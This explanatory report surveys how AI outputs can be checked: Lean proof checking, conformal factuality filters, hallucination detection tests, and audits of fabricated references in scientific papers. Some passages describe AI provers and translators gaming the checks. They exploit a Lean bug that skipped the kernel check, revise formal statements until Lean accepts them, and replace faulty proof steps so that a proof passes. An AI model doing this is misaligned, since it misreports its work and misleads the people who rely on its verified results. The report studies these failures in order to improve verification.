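Users have to measure the error rates of judge models and probes on labelled samples, and those rates can change when the model or subject changes. For some kinds of output, though, a check has a mathematical limit on its errors that is known in advance. The limit is strict for certain answers in logic and mathematics, and much looser for ordinary prose.

### Answers that are easy to check

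In the following formula, each letter stands for a statement that is either true or false:

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

Suppose a model replies that the formula is true when A and C are true and B is false. We can check this by substituting the values. The first bracket holds because A is true, the second because C is true, and the third because B is false, so the answer is correct however the model produced it.

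A formula with 300 true-or-false variables has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of values. Nobody could try them all, but a computer can check a proposed combination almost instantly by substituting its values into the formula. Xu and colleagues list satisfiability, the problem of finding a combination that makes the formula true, among the problems they expect language models to get wrong. But if the program that substitutes the values has no bugs, the check catches every wrong combination and never flags a right one.

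If the model replies that no combination works, there are no values to substitute into the formula. Some formulas, such as "A and not A", have a short proof that they can't be true. But nobody knows a type of proof that stays short for every formula without a solution, and most experts believe there is none. A false claim that no solution exists can therefore be much harder to detect than a false solution.

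### What a proof checker does

Many mathematical claims have no solution to substitute, but they may have a proof that a computer can check. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition of proof that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement Q that follows from two earlier statements, P and "P implies Q".

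Suppose a list's starting assumptions include "If it rained, the street is wet" and "It rained." The next line can then be "The street is wet." Now suppose the second assumption is "The street is wet" and the next line is "It rained." A reader might miss this mistake in a fluent paragraph. A proof checker searches the earlier lines for "If the street is wet, it rained", doesn't find it, and rejects the step, however convincing it sounds.

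Lean, a programming language and proof checker, applies the same idea with a richer set of rules. It takes a theorem and a proof, both written in its formal language. Lean expands the shorthand into a complete proof, and a small core program, the kernel, verifies every step. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe the kernel as the only component that provides mathematical certainty. The kernel certifies that a particular proof establishes a particular formal statement.

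A program can check a supplied proof, even though no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. A language model can therefore search for a proof and Lean can check it, which is consistent with the limits that Imamura describes. If Lean rejects the proof, the theorem may still be true and have a different proof.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) tested this division of labour on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its best agent resolved 9 of them, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler agent, which only alternated between writing proofs with a language model and checking them with Lean, solved the same 9, though it cost more on the hardest. Lean prevented the agents' failed attempts at the other problems from passing as solutions.

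Users still have to guard against some loopholes. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an unproved claim as an axiom, so a finished proof must contain neither. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one command report success without the usual kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, depended on this bug.

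### Checking a 15,000-page proof

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof of the classification takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

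According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026), Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the project produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in a published argument for that theorem and proves the theorem a different way.

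People made these errors, but Lean would reject a gap in a model's argument in the same way. Because Lean checks the steps, nobody has to read all 43.1 million lines to trust them, but a reader does have to check the final theorem and the definitions it uses, which must correctly describe 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

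Lean cannot detect that a theorem differs from the one its author had in mind. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give an example from a test in which an AI agent translated textbook statements into Lean. The textbook states that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. ("Closed" means that multiplying or inverting matrices in the set always gives another matrix in the set.)

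The Lean translation looks almost the same, but it is false. The textbook statement is true, but it takes for granted that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none, so that the operation always has a result. A set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version, although it does not contain the identity.

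The mistake is easy to miss. Three human reviewers rated the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two judge models, rated it 10.

An attempt to prove this translation would at least fail. A translation that is too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1) reaches a maximum. In the correct version, there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. If the translator swaps the order of x and y, the theorem only requires that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself, so a proof of it would pass the kernel but establish nothing about maximums.

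A translation can also contain contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the theorem becomes provable whatever it states. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found such a case in an earlier version of CombiBench, a collection of 100 problems for testing AI provers. They ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, which produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the checks proved that there was a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Many of the variants repeat the same problems, so these counts are not error rates.

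Checking a formal proof does not establish that it matches the written one. OpenAI released a written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", along with a version in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem that Lean checked is still proved, but the check does not show that the written argument is correct, because an AI translator can repair or replace a faulty step to make Lean accept the result.

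Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This worst-case result doesn't estimate how often a translation goes wrong.

### How accurate the translations are

Zhang and colleagues measured this on 227 university-level statements from four textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well formed and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10. For the two newest models in the table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

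| Translator | Well-formed Lean | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting and Lean's error messages | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single attempt | 96% | 83% |

Lean's error messages raised the share of GPT-5.2's translations that were well-formed by 49 percentage points, averaged over different combinations of the other tools, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. A model that revises a statement until Lean accepts it can change the statement's meaning.

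For GPT-5.2 with tools, human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong. For the two newer models, a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real translation errors in only 4 of 54 rejections and attributed the rest to the judge, faulty textbook statements, or both. In nine cases where GPT-5.2 had graded the two models' translations of the same statement differently, a Lean proof showed that the translations were equivalent.

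The newer models' accuracy is therefore probably higher than 83%, but the evidence has gaps. Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also publicly available, so the models may have been trained on them. *The Faithfulness Gap* reports a less favourable figure from a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, in which 19% of an AI translator's statements had changed in meaning.

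Zhang and colleagues also point out that a judge's precision falls as translators improve, as any checker's does when errors become rarer.

A formal proof moves the risk of error from thousands of steps to one statement and its definitions. People or judge models have to check the statement and definitions, and their verdict carries no guarantee.

### Software tests

When a model writes a program, users can run it on inputs for which they know the right output. This exposes many errors, but tests cover only the cases they include. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but fail for 2100, which is not a leap year. A formal proof can cover every year, if the statement being proved defines leap years correctly.

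### Statistical guarantees for ordinary prose

Most claims about medicine or history cannot be written as theorems in Lean. For these, a statistical method can limit how often a filtered answer contains an error. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method, which adapts conformal prediction, a general statistical technique.

The procedure splits an answer into atomic claims and gives higher scores to those that seem more likely to be true. The scores can come from the model's stated confidence or from agreement among repeated answers. The procedure then deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. A set of labelled examples, called the calibration set, determines how high the threshold must be.

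Suppose one calibration answer contains these claims:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Merck makes Ervebo. | 0.9 | True |
| The FDA approved Ervebo in 2019. | 0.8 | True |
| Ervebo protects against every species of Ebola virus. | 0.6 | False |
| Ervebo requires only one dose. | 0.5 | True |

The threshold must be just above 0.6 to remove the false claim. This is the answer's cut-off, the lowest threshold at which no false claim remains. It also removes the true claim about the dose, which scored even lower.

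The user finds the cut-off for each of n calibration answers and chooses an acceptable error rate, α. The threshold for new answers is the kth smallest cut-off, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

Mohri and Hashimoto prove that, for a new answer,

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration answers and an error target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest cut-off. Ranking the new answer's unknown cut-off among the 99 known ones shows why this works. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every false claim.

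The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the filter would then have to delete many more true claims to remove the false ones. The number of labelled answers limits how low the error target can be. With 99 answers, the lowest possible target is 1%, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999.

### What the guarantee costs

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, labelling its answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets by hand. Only about a quarter of its biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing only about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

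An empty answer contains no false claims, so the formula counts it as a success. A filter that deleted everything would meet any target. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that the quality of the result depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones and on how many false claims the model produces.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Suppose 80% of questions are about famous people and 20% about obscure ones. If the filtered answers are fully correct 95% of the time for famous people and 70% for obscure ones, the overall rate is 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. A user who asks only about obscure people would still find errors in 30% of the answers. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 so that the guarantee can hold within subgroups of questions.

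The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 labelled answers into halves, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. The share of correct answers varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation, but someone who calibrates once with a small set may get a threshold that gives a share of correct answers far below the target.

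### Tests on newer models

The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the calibration set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they don't. The experiments used small and medium-sized open models on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, with reference material containing the information needed to answer.

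Chen and colleagues set the threshold using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers, then applied it to an open model's answers. The share of correct answers could then fall below the target, with the largest shortfall in mathematics. A user who switches to a new model may therefore have to label a new calibration set.

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced between 10% and 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the calibration set restored that share to the target but left many more answers empty. They had deliberately broken the theorem's main assumption, so these results don't contradict it. The results do show that the scores could not reliably distinguish the planted errors from true claims, so the filter could remove the errors only by deleting much of the text.

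Chen and colleagues also found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims for the filter at least as well as much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Other recent work changes what the guarantee covers. The original method treats each claim separately, so it can break a chain of reasoning, for example by keeping the correct last line of a calculation but deleting a step it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining steps to support one another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this method requires knowing which steps depend on which, information that may not be available.

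*IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. This guarantee is weaker than Mohri and Hashimoto's. With a 10% target, every answer could contain two false claims out of 20, whereas under their rule at most one answer in ten, on average, may contain any false claim.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

A checker can also flag suspect answers instead of deleting claims, and limit how often it raises a false alarm. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) does this with a statistical hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming that the model is not likely to hallucinate on a given question (the null hypothesis), and flags the question if the evidence against this is strong enough.

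The evidence consists of four scores that measure how much the model's repeated answers vary, including semantic entropy. The calibration set contains only questions that the model answers correctly. For each score, the method calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration questions).

Suppose 19 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 20/1,000, or 2%. A low p-value means the model's answers vary more than they usually do when it is right.

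Testing four scores gives four chances of a false alarm, so for a false-alarm target of 10%, the method uses a limit stricter than 10% for each score. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them, in order, with limits of about 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%, leaving out a small safety margin. The method flags the question if any p-value is at or below its limit. With p-values of 2%, 2.2%, 30% and 50%, the first is above its limit of 1.2%, but the second is below its limit of 2.4%, so the method flags the question.

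With a large enough calibration set, the false-positive rate stays at or below the target with high probability. This guarantee does not cover recall, so even a checker that never flagged anything would meet a 10% target. It also does not cover precision, which still depends on the base rate. Like the scores it combines, the method tends to miss errors that a model repeats.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested the method on four open models that are now old. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 57% to 71% of the hallucination-prone questions in CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and 82% to 91% of those in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It was rarely much worse than the best single score, while some single scores did very badly on one of the datasets.

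These tests did not have the full guarantee, because they used fewer calibration questions (1,000) than the theorem requires and the team adjusted the limits by experiment to reach the 10% rate. The labels may also have made the task easier. A question counted as safe only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers overlapped sufficiently in wording with the reference answer. A question that a model answered correctly 15 times out of 20 therefore counted as prone to hallucination, and the four scores detect such mixed answers.

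## What has reached the scientific literature, and what reliance is justified

Checks help only if someone does them, and published papers show how often authors don't, because anyone can look up the references. Two large audits in 2026 found that fabricated references are becoming more common, but their estimates for the same archive of medical papers differ about twentyfold.

### An audit that counts the excess

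Zhao and colleagues took their 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. arXiv mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv holds preprints in biology, and SSRN holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth is PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles, where the team sampled 10% of recent papers.

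Zhao and colleagues do not try to tell fabricated references apart from real works that the indexes lack. They treat the unmatched share from before language models were in wide use as background error and count only the rise above it:

fabricated references = (unmatched share now − unmatched share before) × number of references.

If 50 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2022 and 89 had none in 2025, the method would attribute the increase of 39, or 0.39% of all references, to fabrication. It would not identify which 39 of the 89 were fabricated.

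Errors that stay constant cancel out in the subtraction, and a smaller audit of survey papers about AI shows why this is an advantage. Its first version reported that 17% of citations could not be resolved. The revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), withdraws that figure as a measure of unresolvable citations because the apparent fabrications came from the software that read the PDFs. The software had joined identifiers to the text that followed them, lost the spaces in titles and mistaken pieces of tables for references. If such faults had affected old and new papers equally, they would have raised both shares Zhao and colleagues compare and left the difference unchanged.

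The method's weakness is that it counts any other change over the same period as fabrication. If papers now cite more software or very recent preprints that the indexes lack, the excess includes those too. This is unlikely to explain most of the rise, given when and where it occurred. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and climbed most steeply from mid-2024. On arXiv, it rose more in subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers with stronger signs also had more unmatched references. However, fast-moving fields may both use more AI and cite newer work, which could explain part of the correlation.

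| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate of fabricated references, but PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the total because it is much larger. The data end in August. Assuming the trends continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

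Most of the unmatched references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a small proportion unmatched (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 points. An editor who looks for obviously bad reference lists will therefore miss most of the affected papers.

### An audit that confirms each case

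Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the other audit as a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), they scanned 2.5 million open-access papers published in PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Badalova and Mayr write that the team counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier belonged to a different work and its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. The team used a language model to help filter out false alarms, such as shortened titles, and people checked a sample.

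The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about a tenfold increase since 2023. News reports often give a twelvefold increase, which is the rise in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Tay reports that this number rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

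At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Some of these papers were only weeks old, and publishers that do not check references may not have known about the problem.

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes two critics of the study. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, says the letter reporting the study omits considerable detail about its methods, though the team validated its approach on 500 records. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls the analysis "simplistic" because it does not separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones.

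### Where the twentyfold difference comes from

Topaz's team verified 97.1 million references in 2.5 million papers, or about 39 per paper. At 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, the rate is

51.3 / (10,000 × 39) = 0.013%.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, 0.27%, is about 20 times as high. Their figure is a few months older, so comparing figures from the same month would probably show a slightly larger gap.

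The main reason is probably that Topaz's team checked only some of the references. The audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, a limitation that Practical Neurology lists. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if an author, a model or a publisher's software had attached another paper's identifier, as ChatGPT did with its references on homocysteine.

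The excluded references are numerous enough to account for the whole gap. The papers contained 125.6 million references, about 50 per paper, so the team left out about 11 per paper. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, 10,000 papers would contain about 1,360 fabricated references, of which the audit found 51. The other 1,300 or so would have to be among the 114,000 references that it left out. About 1.1% of the excluded references would then be fabricated, which is lower than the rate on SSRN and quite plausible for the group where fabrications should be concentrated.

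Topaz's team estimated the precision of its audit but not the recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications it missed, even among the references it checked. Its count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is closer to a total, but it would be too high if ordinary matching failures had also become more common since 2022.

Neither audit proves that a language model caused any particular case. Topaz's team lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues' method does not identify individual fabrications, so it cannot trace one to a model. There is still strong evidence that models caused most of the increase, because it follows their spread over time and across fields.

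### What moderators, reviewers and editors catch

Papers on arXiv do not go through peer review, but volunteer moderators screen them with the help of software. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. The team estimates that 78.8% of fabricated references still pass moderation, because moderators accept far more papers than they reject. Moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, so they stop the other fifth largely by rejecting papers for other faults.

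Journals seem to remove few of the fabricated references that reach them. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This figure may somewhat overstate what journals miss, since some unmatched references are real works that editors had no reason to delete. Publishing in a higher-impact journal offers only limited protection. Journals in the top tenth by impact had markedly lower rates and those in the bottom tenth had higher ones, but there was no clear trend in between.

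Fabricated references have also appeared in papers at computer science conferences. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastically titled blog post, cites an analysis that found them in at least 53 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found almost 300 with at least one fabricated reference. About half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

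Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), who developed RefChecker, one of the five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested, give a larger estimate in *Phantom References*. They ran the tool on papers from four conferences and report that about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 has at least two likely hallucinated references. They count references to nonexistent works and to real works with largely wrong author lists, but not slips such as a wrong year.

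This estimate is sensitive to false alarms. If the checker wrongly flags 0.7% of sound references, about one in twenty papers with 50 references will have two or more flags by chance. But Russinovich and colleagues find increases at several of the conferences after ChatGPT appeared, and some papers with five or more flagged references. A constant rate of false alarms would not produce these results, so the increase is more trustworthy than the exact level.

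Checking by hand can greatly change the estimated number of hallucinated references. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) used software to flag 464 suspicious references in papers on computing education. They searched for each one by hand, and a second person checked those without a credible record. Only 30 met their strict definition, which requires verifiably false information. At the field's main symposium, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they affected 2.3% of papers.

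All of these studies count what reviewers missed, but calculating reviewers' recall also requires knowing what they caught. ACL, the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, states that reviewers for its 2026 meeting identified many nonexistent references and that the organisers rejected those submissions, but it does not give the number. A later check of the final versions found more than 100 accepted papers that still cited nonexistent works.

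Expertise offers no reliable protection either. Topaz had studied AI for 15 years, and he told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, that he knows about hallucinations. He began his audit after an AI tool he was using to polish a manuscript inserted a fabricated reference. CBS News reports that the reference passed several layers of review before an editor noticed it.

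His case also shows that an author may not know which parts of a text need checking. An author who asks a chatbot for references has reason to look them up, but may not think to compare the reference list with the original after asking it to correct grammar. Ordinary file-comparison software would show a change to the list immediately.

### The cost of checking by hand

In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz calls it unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference. A rough calculation supports him. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit have about 44 references each. If looking one up takes two minutes, a reviewer needs about an hour and a half just to confirm that the cited works exist. Checking whether they support the claims they are cited for would take longer.

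The same job would overwhelm an archive. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026. arXiv papers average about 30 references each in Zhao and colleagues' data, so that month's papers would contain about 1.26 million references. Checking them at two minutes each would take 42,000 hours, or a month's work for about 260 full-time staff.

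Software is far cheaper. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper, which would be less than $1,700 for arXiv's October submissions. Confirming the flags takes more work. Denny and colleagues had to investigate more than 15 candidates for each fabrication they confirmed.

Authors can check references more easily than reviewers because they should already have the cited papers open. But Tay cites GhostCite, a study that surveyed 97 researchers and found that 41.5% copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. This habit may predate chatbots, but it did less damage when the entries came from a library database, which might contain a wrong year but rarely a paper that didn't exist.

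### New rules and penalties

Conferences and archives have begun to punish authors for fabricated references, but journals have generally been more lenient. The table shows the rules of four organisations and one publisher.

| Organisation | What triggers action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Hallucinated references or other false content | Rejection without review |
| ACL 2026 | References that experts confirm do not exist | Rejection, even after acceptance |
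| arXiv, since May 2026 | Clear proof that authors did not check a model's output | One-year ban, with conditions afterwards |
| EMNLP 2026 | Any reference that nobody can verify | Possible rejection, and possible exclusion of all authors in 2026 and 2027 |
| Taylor & Francis | Problematic references | Return to the author, or usually rejection if there are more than a few |

ICLR, a machine-learning conference, considers authors to have violated its code of ethics if their papers contain hallucinated references. It also rejects papers if their authors used language models extensively without disclosing it. The NeurIPS board responded less decisively when the faulty papers from its 2025 meeting came to light in January 2026, saying that it was monitoring developments.

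ACL's organisers used software to find suspicious citations in the final versions of papers, and senior members of the programme committee then reviewed every flag. This review matters because such tools often flag sound references. The rejections applied whether a person or a model had written the reference. Authors can resubmit a rejected paper, but only through the normal process.

EMNLP 2026 screened every reference in every submission, according to GPTZero, which supplied the detector. Senior committee members examine the references it flags.

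arXiv's penalty became public through posts by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section. FlowingData (2026) reproduces his statement that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were generated. The penalty applies to submissions with "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". As 404 Media reports, his examples include hallucinated references and leftover remarks by the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers. Authors lose the right to submit for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will.

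The conditions are milder in practice. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that only some authors must meet the peer-review requirement, depending on why they were suspended. The requirement typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers. arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible, but only if they agreed to be listed. If a member of a very large collaboration posts a faulty paper without permission, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm each ban and that authors can appeal.

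Research-integrity experts consulted by Times Higher Education welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. arXiv uses a detection algorithm and relies on readers to report papers it misses. Sigurðsson says the hard part is testing and deploying such tools, because they soon become outdated as models improve and authors adapt. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two submissions a month, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). It received 42,000 papers in October, which suggests that the limit has not yet reduced the moderators' workload.

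Experts disagree about whether to retract published papers that contain hallucinated references. In a commentary published with Topaz's audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argue that such papers should be retracted. They expect this to make authors check more carefully. David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the reference matters to the paper's results. Topaz agrees. He notes that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and thinks a correction would be more proportionate if these were incidental. One paper in the audit had 18 fabricated references out of 30, which is much harder to excuse.

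The dispute is about what readers can infer about the rest of a paper from a single fabricated reference. Dietterich says "we can't trust anything in the paper." Fabricated references were more common in manuscripts that arXiv rejected, mostly for other reasons, which gives his view some support. But a higher average rate of problems does not show that a particular paper is unsound, and Topaz's own manuscript would have failed the same test. A fabricated reference is a good reason to examine the whole paper, but it is weak evidence about the paper's results. Retraction without that examination is hard to justify on scientific grounds, though it may work as a deterrent.

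PLOS, an open-access publisher, told Retraction Watch that it does not automatically classify fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. It is exploring ways to screen references in all its journals. Some publishers have retracted the worst cases. Tay describes a book on machine learning that Springer Nature withdrew after it could not verify 25 of its 46 references.

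### When using a model saves time

Using a model is worthwhile if the time it saves is greater than the time spent checking plus the expected cost of the errors that remain. For a text with N claims,

time saved > N × c + N × b × (1 − r) × L,

where c is the time needed to check one claim, b is the base rate of faulty claims, r is the recall of the check, and L is the cost of each missed error, expressed as time.

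This example compares a researcher who has a model turn a page of notes into prose with one who has it write a literature review in an unfamiliar field. The prose made from the notes contains 20 claims, of which 2% are faulty, and the review contains 100, of which 25% are faulty. Each missed error loses the researcher an hour. The 25% is close to the lowest rate in Onweller and colleagues' audit, and the other numbers here and below are invented. Times below are in minutes.

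| Task and check | Time saved before checking | Checking time | Faulty claims caught | Expected cost of missed errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose from notes, compared with the notes | 60 | 10 | 90% | 2 | 48 |
| Review, confirming only that references exist | 600 | 100 | 0% | 1,500 | −1,000 |
| Review, reading each source | 600 | 800 | 90% | 150 | −350 |
| Review, with the relevant passage shown beside each claim | 600 | 300 | 80% | 300 | 0 |

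The review saves ten times as much time at first, but it never produces a net saving. Much of the initial saving comes from not reading the sources, and a proper check requires reading them. The quick lookup is the worst option here because all the faulty claims in the example cite real papers that do not support them.

The result depends heavily on how much time a missed error wastes. If it wastes only ten minutes, as it might in a private memo, even the quick lookup saves the researcher a net 250 minutes. If it wastes ten hours, the version with passages shown loses 45 hours overall, while prose from notes still saves 26 minutes. Errors in medical papers can do far more harm than that. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, warn that fabricated or unsupported citations could distort estimates of risk and recommendations for treatment. Some of the fabricated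 references that Topaz's team found already appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to write clinical guidelines.

The formula also explains why familiarity matters so much. A specialist recognises most of the cited papers, so checking is faster and recall is higher. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On arXiv, researchers listed last on papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than those listed last on comparable papers. This figure does not isolate the effect of expertise, because less experienced researchers may also use models more.

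Readers and patients suffer most of the harm from a missed error, so an author who considers only the consequences for themselves will check too little. Penalties give that author more reason to check. Suppose an author takes 40 references from a chatbot that fabricates 7% of them. If the errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one is fabricated. If arXiv catches only one such paper in a hundred, and a year's ban is as bad for the author as losing 100 hours, the expected penalty is about 57 minutes. Looking up all 40 references at a minute each takes 40 minutes, so even weak enforcement can make checking worthwhile.

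The ban gives authors much less reason to check whether their sources support their claims. A person can misread a real paper as easily as a model can, so an unsupported claim is rarely clear proof that nobody checked the model's output.

### Restricting use or requiring checks

Topaz, who still uses AI in his own work, thinks verification should be part of how people write and publish. Tay takes a similar view of research tools that cite only papers from a database. In an informal test of 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, an automatic checker matched 93 and flagged 7. All seven were real works with faulty or missing details. With no fabrications among 100 references, the true rate could still be up to about 3%, but that is well below the rate for references that chatbots produce from memory.

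ACL and arXiv accept this position in principle, since their rules allow the use of models but penalize unchecked output. The uses that Alkaissi and McFarlane found helpful are also consistent with it.

The case for restricting use is strongest where checking cannot find the fault. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that the bigger problem is citations that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and that researchers are far from being able to detect these. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of bias in papers with fabricated references. Even the valid references in these papers favoured authors who were already productive and widely cited, compared with the references in similar papers. An author could confirm that every cited work exists and supports its claim, and still publish a review that overlooks less famous research. Readers who did not know the field could not tell from the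 text what was missing.

People also skip required checks, so a rule that allows only checked use may in practice allow a good deal of unchecked use. But a ban on the tools would be harder to enforce than a rule about their output. Bove cites a medical journal that found AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, although only 9% of authors had disclosed using AI. An editor can seldom prove that a model wrote a paragraph, but can usually find out whether an article exists by looking it up.

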